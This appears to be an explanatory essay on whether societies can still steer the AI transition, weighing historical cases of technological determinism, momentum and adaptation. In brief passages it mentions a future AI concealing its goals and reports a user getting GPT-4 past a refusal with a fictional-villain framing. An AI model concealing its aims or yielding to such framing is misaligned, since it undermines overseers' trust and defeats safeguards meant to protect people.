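# Can deliberate human choice still shape the outcome of the AI transition?

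## What shaping the AI transition would mean

The AI transition is the change from a world in which people do nearly all skilled thinking and deciding to one in which AI systems can do most of it. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about whether societies can still choose how that change goes. Their dispute is partly about AI and partly about how much any society controls its technology, which historians and philosophers of technology have debated for decades. It concerns collective agency, the ability of a society to choose between possible outcomes and make its choice take effect. A parliament that passes a law nobody can enforce is not exercising collective agency, because its choice has no effect.

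The question became pressing in 2026 because AI had advanced so quickly. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from struggling to write a single sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. Many people in the field now expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, and some expect it within months. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described talking to someone at a large lab who assumed that nobody could now stop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This is one anonymous remark retold by a critic, though Teslo found such resignation common in San Francisco. Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human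 Sovereignty*, warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta all want humans to keep authority over society's future, but disagree about whether people could surrender that authority or lose the means to exercise it.

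### Four things a choice could change

The question of whether a society can "shape" a technology combines several questions that can have different answers. A society might decide whether anyone builds the technology, when it arrives, in what order its parts come, and what form they take, such as one large network or many small ones. It might also decide who controls the technology and who gains from it.

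Electric power shows that even when a technology is sure to arrive, the form it takes can vary widely. Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compared London with Chicago early in the twentieth century. Both were great industrial cities that were going to have electricity in some form, despite their very different politics. But Chicago had a single system with a few large turbine stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities running 70 generating stations, with 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. Its costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity by the standards of American and German cities.

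Hughes found no technical cause. British physics was strong, the universities taught electrical engineering about as well as their rivals abroad, and engineers admired the design of London's small stations. The cause was Parliament's regulation of electricity supply, through a series of acts beginning in 1882. The British valued their parishes, vestries and counties, and local authorities could not have regulated or bought a power system that crossed those boundaries. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said that Britain had protected local government in this way for many years. The decision to keep electricity under local control therefore also determined the form of the power system and slowed its spread.

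Parliament's choice took effect, but probably no one in Parliament wanted ten frequencies. A society can have real influence over a technology and still end up with a result that nobody picked. Hughes also chose the comparison to argue against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines what society becomes. One pair of cities is weak evidence of how often societies have this much room to choose. Melvin Kranzberg, another historian of technology, did make the general claim that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings.

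In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) drew a related distinction between "yes or no" choices about adopting a technology and choices about its design once adoption is settled. One of his cases, about who gains from a technology, is the mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Publicly funded agricultural research had long favoured large farms, and the gains went to them, though nobody had plotted this outcome.

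Winner also thought that some technologies leave almost no choice about how they are controlled. An atom bomb needs a strict, centralised chain of command under any regime, so a society that adopts the bomb must also accept that chain of command. It is unsettled which kind of technology AI resembles, even within a single essay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating AI models much as governments regulate aircraft, but added that the strongest systems might soon look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

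Much of the current argument about AI assumes that someone will build it, and concerns when, in what form and under whose control. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of disaster are not fixed but depend on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On the question of control, Anaïs Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cited Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and argued that teachers and people living near a proposed data center should also have a say.

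### Steering, adaptation and whose choice it is

Steering means choosing in advance which technologies people build, in what order, and under whose control. Adaptation means changing laws, institutions, skills and habits in response to a technology that is arriving or has arrived. Amodei's policy essay contains both steering measures, such as mandatory outside testing of the largest models with a government power to block their release, and adaptation measures, such as wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. Some measures combine elements of both. For example, a tax incentive for employers who avoid layoffs responds to AI, but it also slows the rate at which AI displaces workers.

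Some scholars complain that public debate about AI is now only about how to adapt to it. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary used the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and health insurance that does not depend on having a job. Zachary argued that this treats AI as an outside force that people can at best put guardrails around, whereas most scholars of technology hold that society shapes what its engineers build. In *Acting Upon Us* (2026), Pamela Tudge and Schmitt went further and called technological determinism a trap that makes the choices of a powerful few look inevitable and leaves everyone else with nothing to do but adapt.

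The complaint is fair about the rhetoric but probably too harsh about adaptation. A shorter working week at full pay would be a large collective decision about who gains from AI. A society that only adapts gives up its say over what arrives and when, which is a serious loss, but it keeps some agency. Tudge and Schmitt's evidence for steering is also modest. They described artists who turned industrial robots to new ends, including a robotic arm that plays with a cat, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose makers put efficiency ahead of scale. These cases show that more than one design is possible, but they don't show that a whole society could redirect an industry.

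It also matters who is choosing. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He announced the delay together with a call for guardrails on the industry (Avery Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was an example of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping work on them. But it was one company's decision and bound no other lab, whereas Parliament's electricity acts applied to every utility in London whether it agreed or not.

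Individual users are in a weaker position than a company. Daly recalled being free to choose which news stories to read without knowing why those stories had appeared on the screen. Millions of people can choose freely in this sense every day and together produce an outcome that none of them had a chance to vote on.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing complicates all of this. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. The best-known wording appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

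Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then it was very hard to change anything. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), by the philosopher Marvin Croy, sets this reasoning out as a formal argument that control fails whether people attempt it early or late. Early control depends on predicting a technology's effects, and the predictions are unreliable. If people wait and react to the effects instead, the technology has already become rigid, because other technologies have grown up around it and changing one means changing many.

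Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since prediction was beyond reach, he recommended making late changes easier by preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little lasting damage. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists several related strategies, including keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. For example, a system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large plants that depend on specialised and costly infrastructure.

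Croy raised good objections to the remedy. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any to monitor. The advice is therefore hardest to apply in the period for which Collingridge meant it. A less flexible path may also be the reasonable choice when time is short, as in the race to the moon.

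Croy's other point, that ignorance comes in degrees, is a stronger objection to the dilemma as a strict either-or. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about electric cars, but they could foresee far more than anyone in 1908 could about petrol ones. Between the early stage and the late one, there may be a period when people know enough to act sensibly and can still do so without too much difficulty.

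Amodei in effect argues that AI policy is in that stretch. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law could easily have missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53. Collingridge would call these measures corrigible, since they were fairly easy to revise, and they also helped people learn more about the risks. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were plain, pointing to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, and called for binding rules. Amodei also feared that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei heads a company that the rules would govern, and a critic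 could argue from the same history that waiting for evidence used up the years when AI was easiest to control.

### Technological momentum

Hughes, the historian of London's power stations, gave a different account of why late change is hard. Society shapes a young technological system, as it did London's power system. As the system grows, it gathers what Hughes called momentum, and society increasingly has to adapt to it. Zachary's obituary essay in The New Atlantis, *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, quotes Hughes likening the momentum of mature systems to "inertia of motion". The mass in this comparison consists mostly of organisations and people with an interest in keeping the system going. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) gives Hughes's list, which includes businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools, and adds the QWERTY keyboard,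 which has outlasted its competitors, as an example of the effect of momentum.

Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to change at a late stage mainly because they interlock and are costly to alter. Hughes added that people who would lose from the change can organise against it. Cars are again an example. In the American Heritage interview, Hughes remarked that Americans were still driving big cars, designed for the cheap energy of the 1930s, long after oil had become harder to get.

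Winner thought that the original flexibility of a technology vanishes "for all practical purposes" once a society has made its first commitments. Hughes was less absolute. According to Zachary, Hughes saw the opposition to nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s as part of the end of a century of American enthusiasm for technology, and continued to insist that the public could make choices about the technology it uses. Momentum in this sense makes it hard to change the course of a mature system, but people sometimes do it despite the difficulty.

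The two ideas together explain the word "still" in the question of whether deliberate choice can still shape the AI transition. A society that waits learns more about a technology but becomes less able to change it. AI is hard to place in this process because the industry may already be gaining momentum while the technology remains hard to predict. The commitments that Hughes described are already piling up. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centers' electricity demand rose 17 percent in 2025, while overall electricity demand rose 3 percent. Yet nobody knows what the models of two years from now will be able to do.

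### Three answers and four disputes

People who have thought about this tend to hold one of three positions. The first is that deliberate choice changes little, because competition and the logic of the technology push every society towards much the same outcome. The second is that societies will adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies, late and with some damage, but successfully. The third is that deliberate choice can still shape the outcome, but the time for it is short.

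They disagree on four points. The first is what earlier societies really decided when printing, the telegraph, radio and the internet arrived, and how much difference those decisions made. The second is whether AI moves faster than institutions can respond. The third is whether companies or states can hold back a technology that would give them an advantage over their rivals. The fourth is when choices about AI reach lock-in, the state in which an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to change.

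## The view that deliberate choice changes little

Some people think deliberate choice changes little because competition and the logic of invention determine what a society ends up with, whatever anyone decides. Others think the outcome may well be open, but that nobody can foresee the effects of a choice well enough to aim for a good outcome. These arguments are independent, so someone who answers the first still has to deal with the second.

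### The argument from incentives

The bluntest recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They were arguing against the common hope that developers could build AI tools to help people with their jobs, and stop short of AI agents that would take over the jobs entirely. Their argument has roughly these steps:

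1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, someone soon invents it.
2. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar technologies even without any contact, because there is often only one efficient solution.
3. No society can permanently forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers will be a technology of this kind, and AI that only assists them will not be a good enough substitute.
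5. Someone will therefore build AI that can do virtually all human jobs, whatever any one company or country decides.

People who hold this view cite simultaneous invention as evidence that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton held that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining. Barnett and colleagues add a case from AI, inferring from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train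 a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. Such cases are weaker evidence about what whole societies can do, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Both lived in countries that rewarded industrial invention, so the coincidence doesn't show what would have happened if both governments had opposed it.

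The main example of convergence is the Spanish and the Aztecs, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which separately evolved much the same camera-like design. But only Spain had ocean-going fleets. The two societies may have been on similar paths, but how far each had got helped decide which one ruled the other.

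The essay supports its claim about forgoing technologies by contrasting nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them despite efforts to prevent it. The essay also mentions failed attempts to control the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption. It treats human cloning as an apparent exception, on the grounds that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

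Barnett and colleagues then argue that full automation will follow because human workers are a bottleneck. However good a cleaner's vacuum is, each room still needs a person in it. But if a robot can clean a room alone, a manufacturer can make a thousand copies and clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so businesses and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind.

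The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Early on, it says that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. After discussing weapons and cloning, it allows that "delaying or regulating" the use of a powerful technology may be possible, and says only that giving it up entirely seems beyond human capabilities. It also urges people to hurry automation along, partly because this could lead to cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. That only makes sense if people have some choice over timing and timing matters a great deal. For example, someone who is now seventy could benefit from a cure that arrives in 2035, but probably not from one that arrives in 2060.

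The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineering jobs, so its authors have a commercial reason to persuade talented people that the work will go ahead with or without them. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to examine closely the steps that are weakly supported by examples.

### Competition as the mechanism

The Mechanize essay says little about how incentives prevail over people's objections. Allan Dafoe explains this better. He studied technological determinism as an academic, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Historians who opposed determinism often said that a technology merely opens a door and leaves people free to walk through it or not. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition forces them through, an argument he repeated in a 2025 interview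 with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

The mechanism is a kind of selection. Most groups can ignore a new technology or use it however they like until one group uses it to become richer or better armed. Its rivals must then adopt the technology too, or they will lose resources to that group. This use of the technology can therefore spread even if most people dislike it. Few wars are needed, because governments anticipate what would happen if they fell behind. Dafoe compares this anticipation to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, which saves engineers from crashing a series of planes.

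Competition is one of several layers in this picture. People have the most freedom in the lower layers, which include psychology and culture. Two friends can build more or less what they like, but if they want everyone to use it, they need money and run into groups with other aims, and economic and military pressures begin to matter. Dafoe put the natural environment at the top because a society can outdo all its rivals and still ruin the land it depends on.

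Dafoe also separates several claims that people lump together as technological determinism, and they have quite different implications for choice:

- **Technological politics** is the idea that people can pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- **Technological momentum** is the inertia that Hughes saw in mature systems such as electric power.
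- **Unintended consequences** may leave societies drifting from one unplanned effect to the next, which was one of Winner's worries.
- **Long-run trends** seem to continue whatever particular people want. Dafoe's examples include the growing amount of energy that civilisations use and Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

The long-run trends, which Dafoe's selection mechanism is meant to explain, are the real challenge to collective agency. The Parisian case hardly counts against it, since there a government used a technology to get its way.

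Many historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism because, when they look closely at an invention, they find competing visions, dead ends, and several designs that might have won. Dafoe thinks they are right about what they see but wrong to dismiss patterns that only show up at a larger scale. Researchers who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be mistaken to ignore a colleague who noticed that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead, even if nobody could yet explain why. Military competition is also easier to see at a larger scale. It is everywhere over several centuries, but a historian who studies one workshop for ten years may never come across it.

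Dafoe's best case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had largely lost the technology. The samurai order lasted more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and handed out white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, and then Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

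The case supports Dafoe, but it also shows how much room for choice the mechanism can leave. Japan's choice lasted more than two hundred years, long enough to matter to the people who lived under it, because Japan was an island and hard to invade. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. So the pressure is strong when rivals are close and the technology gives them a large advantage that they can use soon. Distance and peace weaken it. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still move a government to act.

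Hughes used London's fragmented electricity supply to show that politics can shape a technology. Dafoe uses the same history to show that the effect did not last, because local power stations eventually became too expensive and a wartime crisis pushed Britain towards a national grid. Both readings seem historically right to me, since Londoners had a different power system for decades but eventually lost it.

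Some evidence also comes from outside individual case studies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition among states affects how willing leaders are to pass policies that speed adoption. This fits Dafoe's mechanism well, but it also means that the pressure varies. If competition speeds adoption, a calmer international system should slow it, and how calm the system is depends partly on what governments do.

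### Can people change what gets built?

Some replies to the determinists dispute that certain technologies are bound to appear. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* likens the Mechanize position to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before anyone is born. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is working on AI models that individual users control.

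Drago's favourite example is the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica put on toys but didn't use for carts or wagons. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals, but Drago doesn't accept it, because people can push a cart or a wheelbarrow themselves. The Maya even built paved causeways, including one that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. The Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Other technologies disappeared after people had invented them. Greek craftsmen made a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

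These cases weaken the claim that similar societies reliably find the same efficient solution, but they weaken Dafoe's version much less. The Aztecs had no neighbours who used carts to supply larger armies, so on Dafoe's account they were under little pressure to build any. When rivals who used wheels did arrive, wheeled transport was permanently adopted.

Drago expected this answer and called it unfalsifiable. If a society fails to adopt a technology, the determinist can say that it eventually will or, if it never does, that the technology wasn't decisive. The charge is fair to the looser passages of the Mechanize essay, which set no deadline. I think it is less fair to the treatment of cloning, where Barnett and colleagues argue that cloned children would take decades to grow up and give anyone an edge, a claim that can be checked separately. A determinist can make the theory testable by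 estimating a technology's advantage before looking at who adopted it. A society that gave up a clearly decisive technology while hostile neighbours used it, and then prospered for generations, would be strong evidence against Dafoe's view.

Renewable energy is a better objection. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors put money into solar and wind power while both were still too expensive to compete, and companies learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they produced more of it. Renewable power can now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can restrain a technology when they have a substitute that works about as well. But if people can deliberately create that substitute, the condition the whole argument depends on is itself open to choice.

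Drago hopes for a similar substitute in AI, which would be augmentative AI, or systems that help a person complete a task instead of replacing the person. Drago suggests models that learn one user's knowledge and values and work for that user alone, cheap models that small firms run on their own machines, and very capable narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Ordinary people would want to buy such tools to stay employable, and a large market would give developers quick feedback and bring down costs.

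One weakness of the analogy is that electricity buyers don't care whether their power came from a solar panel or a coal plant, while an employer choosing between an assisted worker and a fully automated service does care, because the worker needs a salary. Drago's case also relied on the state of AI in 2025, when autonomous agents were still clumsy and assistance was plainly more useful. Amodei's description of models doing most of the programming at the big AI companies suggests that this has changed quickly. Augmentation might still win in some kinds of work, but the subsidy for it would have to be large and come soon, and it might have to continue for as long as human workers cost more than machines.

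### Timing, order and control

Other replies don't dispute where technology is heading, only how much the destination matters. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it, and Drago credits it with creating an early market for the integrated circuit. Here a government clearly changed when a technology arrived. But the example is awkward for an opponent of Dafoe, because the government was acting out of rivalry with the Soviet Union.

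Drago tells the history of AI in the same way. Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind current language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation, and later released ChatGPT even though most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer. Dafoe's view implies a much smaller effect. The basic mathematics of training neural networks existed for years before it had much impact, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, someone was likely to find the remaining pieces. A particular decision could therefore move the date within a window of time, but neither Drago nor Dafoe has a way to measure how wide that window was.

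The order in which technologies arrive may be easier to change than the technologies themselves. Differential technological development applies this idea by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't depend on the combustion engine and so could have been ready before cars spread, instead of decades later. Vaccines developed ahead of an outbreak are a similar case.

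The market may undo some deliberate efforts to make AI safer, or might have produced the same results without them. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method turned out to be what companies needed to make a useful product. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that without those researchers, it might have come about two years later. Dafoe still thinks safety research is a very good investment, but wants more of it to go into problems that the market will not solve in time, such as a future system that conceals what it is trying to do.

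Individuals can also matter, sometimes enormously. On 26 September 1983, a malfunctioning satellite led Soviet early-warning systems to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. If he had followed protocol, his report might have started a nuclear war. Opponents of determinism cite such moments to argue that history is very sensitive to small events, and that many small differences should add up to very different futures.

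Petrov's decision is a very strong example of one person's choice mattering. It had little effect on which technologies people built, since both superpowers kept their missiles. A nuclear war would have had a large effect, because people can develop later technologies only if civilisation survives. Small differences may not usually add up, however, since systems sometimes return to their earlier course. Dafoe points out that Germany and Japan recovered from the devastation of the Second World War within about a decade and returned to roughly their earlier growth path. Competition could similarly keep technology on course while leaving a society's safety, politics or survival open to chance and individual judgement.

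Who benefits from automation is the most open question of all, as the Mechanize founders' own writing shows. Matthew Barnett, in an article that Drago quotes, put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. The company has since argued that people will live well anyway, because governments already redistribute income on a large scale and would continue to. That may be true, but it is a prediction about taxes, welfare and political power, and it doesn't follow from the fact that inventors working separately tend to arrive at the same invention, as they did with the telephone. Drago objects that the governments of many oil-rich states don't depend on their people's work and spend little on them. Even someone who thinks automation is wholly inevitable therefore needs a view on whether deliberate choice can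 affect who benefits.

### Can anyone see far enough to steer?

Dafoe notes that choosing between two technological paths requires predicting where each one leads, including the later technologies that will branch off from it and their indirect effects. If nobody can do this, collective agency loses much of its value, even in a society with full control over which path it takes.

The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen observed that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and compared AI to the arrival of the printing press. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also played some part in the wars of religion and later in the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. No one in Gutenberg's time foresaw this, and Cowen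 thinks no one can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", the position that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity. Cowen also thinks long discussion tends to make people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might collapse than how a future society would hold together.

Cowen still sees a use for some deliberate effort. In the essay, he supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he has funded some of it. He objects to halting or slowing AI. He thinks the calm period is ending anyway, so people cannot leave things as they are and might as well get something in return for the upheaval.

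This fits badly with the argument from incentives, in which Barnett and colleagues claim to know that the economy will end up fully automated. If Cowen is right that every specific long-run scenario is unlikely, then so is that one, and a person can't comfortably use both arguments.

Ben Garfinkel (2018), who later became executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well, in a way that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today. It is hard to think of anything. The Industrial Revolution was hugely important, but people can have little leverage over important events. Leverage requires an outcome that could go either way, will last, and has predictable long-run value. Beyond the major religions, Garfinkel could find few examples of choices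 that stuck for a very long time, and fewer still where people could have told in advance which choice was better.

Garfinkel was nevertheless fairly optimistic about working on AI safety and governance. No other cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future, and this one at least offered plausible ways. It was also badly neglected. Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on it with very long-term effects in mind.

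In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel went further and questioned the common fear that humanity will "lose control" of its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states, slavery and stricter social hierarchies would follow. As long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, no generation really chooses what comes after it. But Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different, because it could give humanity a rare opportunity to coordinate, settle some things permanently and take control for the first time. If so, the long history without control would make the AI transition more important. Whether this would be good depends on how well the generation in control would choose.

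Garfinkel's test is very demanding because it requires benefits that last for centuries and that someone could have foreseen at the start. Most people who want to shape the AI transition would be satisfied with less. A law that kept small children out of cotton mills would have been worth passing in 1800 even if no one could trace its effects on the twenty-first century.

### What follows from not knowing

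Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. Alexander said that people had reasoned this way for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come, so they behaved as if it were far away, even though it could have been close. AI then advanced faster than most of them expected.

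Alexander is right that ignorance alone gives no reason to feel safe, but he doesn't summarize Cowen quite fairly. Cowen expected a great deal of disruption, and his case for going ahead depended on the claim that standing still was impossible. But that case is also full of forecasts. In the same Marginal Revolution essay, Cowen predicted that the good effects of AI would considerably outweigh the bad, that it might prolong American dominance, that waiting would bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that international cooperation was not available. These may be good guesses, but someone who makes them is not radically agnostic and has to let people who are worried about AI make guesses too.

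Another difficulty is that Cowen's examples are all about distant social effects, while many warnings about AI concern near-term technical failures. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* gave the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without a theory of what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether a model helps people write malicious software without knowing what AI will do to marriage or religion.

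Uncertainty also makes reversible actions more attractive. A permanent ban and an irrevocable decision to hand power to machines both require a lot of confidence about the future. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct was meant for people who lack that confidence. A government can require developers to report serious incidents, test models before release, or slow development for a few months, and it can drop any of these measures if they prove pointless. They have drawbacks, and a delay is only partly reversible if a rival uses the time to get ahead. But governments can adopt them without foreseeing an upheaval comparable to the wars of religion.

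Past forecasts give some evidence of how much people can foresee. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in one survey was close on four of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. It was also too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. The median forecast there was 60 percent, and a correction after publication raised the result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which doubled the error.

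Forecasting errors that mostly go in one direction would be much less of a problem for anyone trying to steer the AI transition than errors that go in both directions. A government that knows its advisers tend to expect progress too late can prepare its testing rules and its help for displaced workers earlier than they recommend. It shouldn't overcorrect, because two misses in one survey are weak evidence of a bias, and any bias could shrink or reverse.

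None of this disproves Cowen, who accepted that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly. Predicting benchmark scores is also very different from predicting how AI will affect wages, elections or family life. But much of the work of steering the AI transition requires only short-term forecasts. For example, to decide when hospitals and power companies must strengthen their defences, a government needs a fair idea of how well AI will be able to hack in a year or two. The government would be wise to allow for AI gaining these abilities sooner than forecasters predict, because the survey's forecast underestimated hacking more than any other skill it covered.

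## The view that societies will adapt as they did to earlier technologies

Many people who think nobody can foresee where AI will lead still expect a tolerable outcome. They point out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or electricity either, and that societies coped by changing their laws, institutions and habits once the effects appeared. On this view, societies exercise collective agency mostly by adapting, and they can adapt well without predicting a technology's whole course.

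### Twenty generations of information revolutions

The historian Ada Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, argued that upheaval in how people share information has been normal for about twenty generations. Better paper, woodblocks, movable type, pamphlets, the telegraph, radio and television arrived one after another, each in stages. In 1517, Luther's Ninety-Five Theses went from Wittenberg into print in London in only seventeen days, when people in both cities could still remember scribes taking six months to copy a book.

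Fake news is Palmer's best example of adaptation. People worried about it in Shakespeare's day, and in 1835 the New York Sun ran stories about men on the Moon. New media made lies more convincing until audiences learned the tricks. The propaganda of the world wars now looks clumsy, and Palmer expects people to learn to see through AI fakes too. That seems likely over a generation, but someone who enlisted because of a false story gained nothing when the public became more sceptical twenty years later. It is also hard to know how many old fakes people never saw through.

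Palmer mostly blames policy rather than the tools for the harm to workers. Scribes, quill-makers and typists needed retraining or a safety net when their work disappeared. Accountants had an easier time because they learned to use spreadsheets, which did weeks of their work in seconds, and went on to do more. Palmer says artists who fear AI were already struggling because copyright mainly serves monopolies and most of the profit from a hit song goes to shareholders. She compares this system to a leaky cup, which people should mend instead of fearing what they pour into it.

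Palmer grants that this revolution will be faster, but she replies that people now understand safety nets, which Gutenberg's contemporaries did not, and have centuries of examples of transitions that went well or badly. Governments that know how to build safety nets may still build them too late, though, and Palmer doesn't estimate how quickly they could do it. Her evidence that people were already coping is also thin. GPT-4 refused to write a speech in favour of taking the vote from the poor, which GPT-3.5 had written, but complied once she claimed the speech was for the villain of a play.

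The media theorist Jeff Jarvis draws a lesson about patience from the same history. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), he wrote that the essay, the modern novel, the newspaper and a market for printed plays appeared only around 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg's Bible. Early readers distrusted print because anyone could publish a pamphlet and it was often unclear where a pamphlet came from. Jarvis thinks a technology becomes important when it gets boring, because people then stop noticing it as technology. He doubts that controlling AI is the right goal and thinks the danger lies in human failings.

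The slow growth of print culture is good evidence that a technology's first uses reveal little about its later ones. Nobody in 1460 could have written sensible rules for newspapers. But this slow growth also implies a very long adaptation lag, the time between a capability appearing and society developing a working response to it. If AI keeps changing substantially each year, people may never have one version long enough to get used to it.

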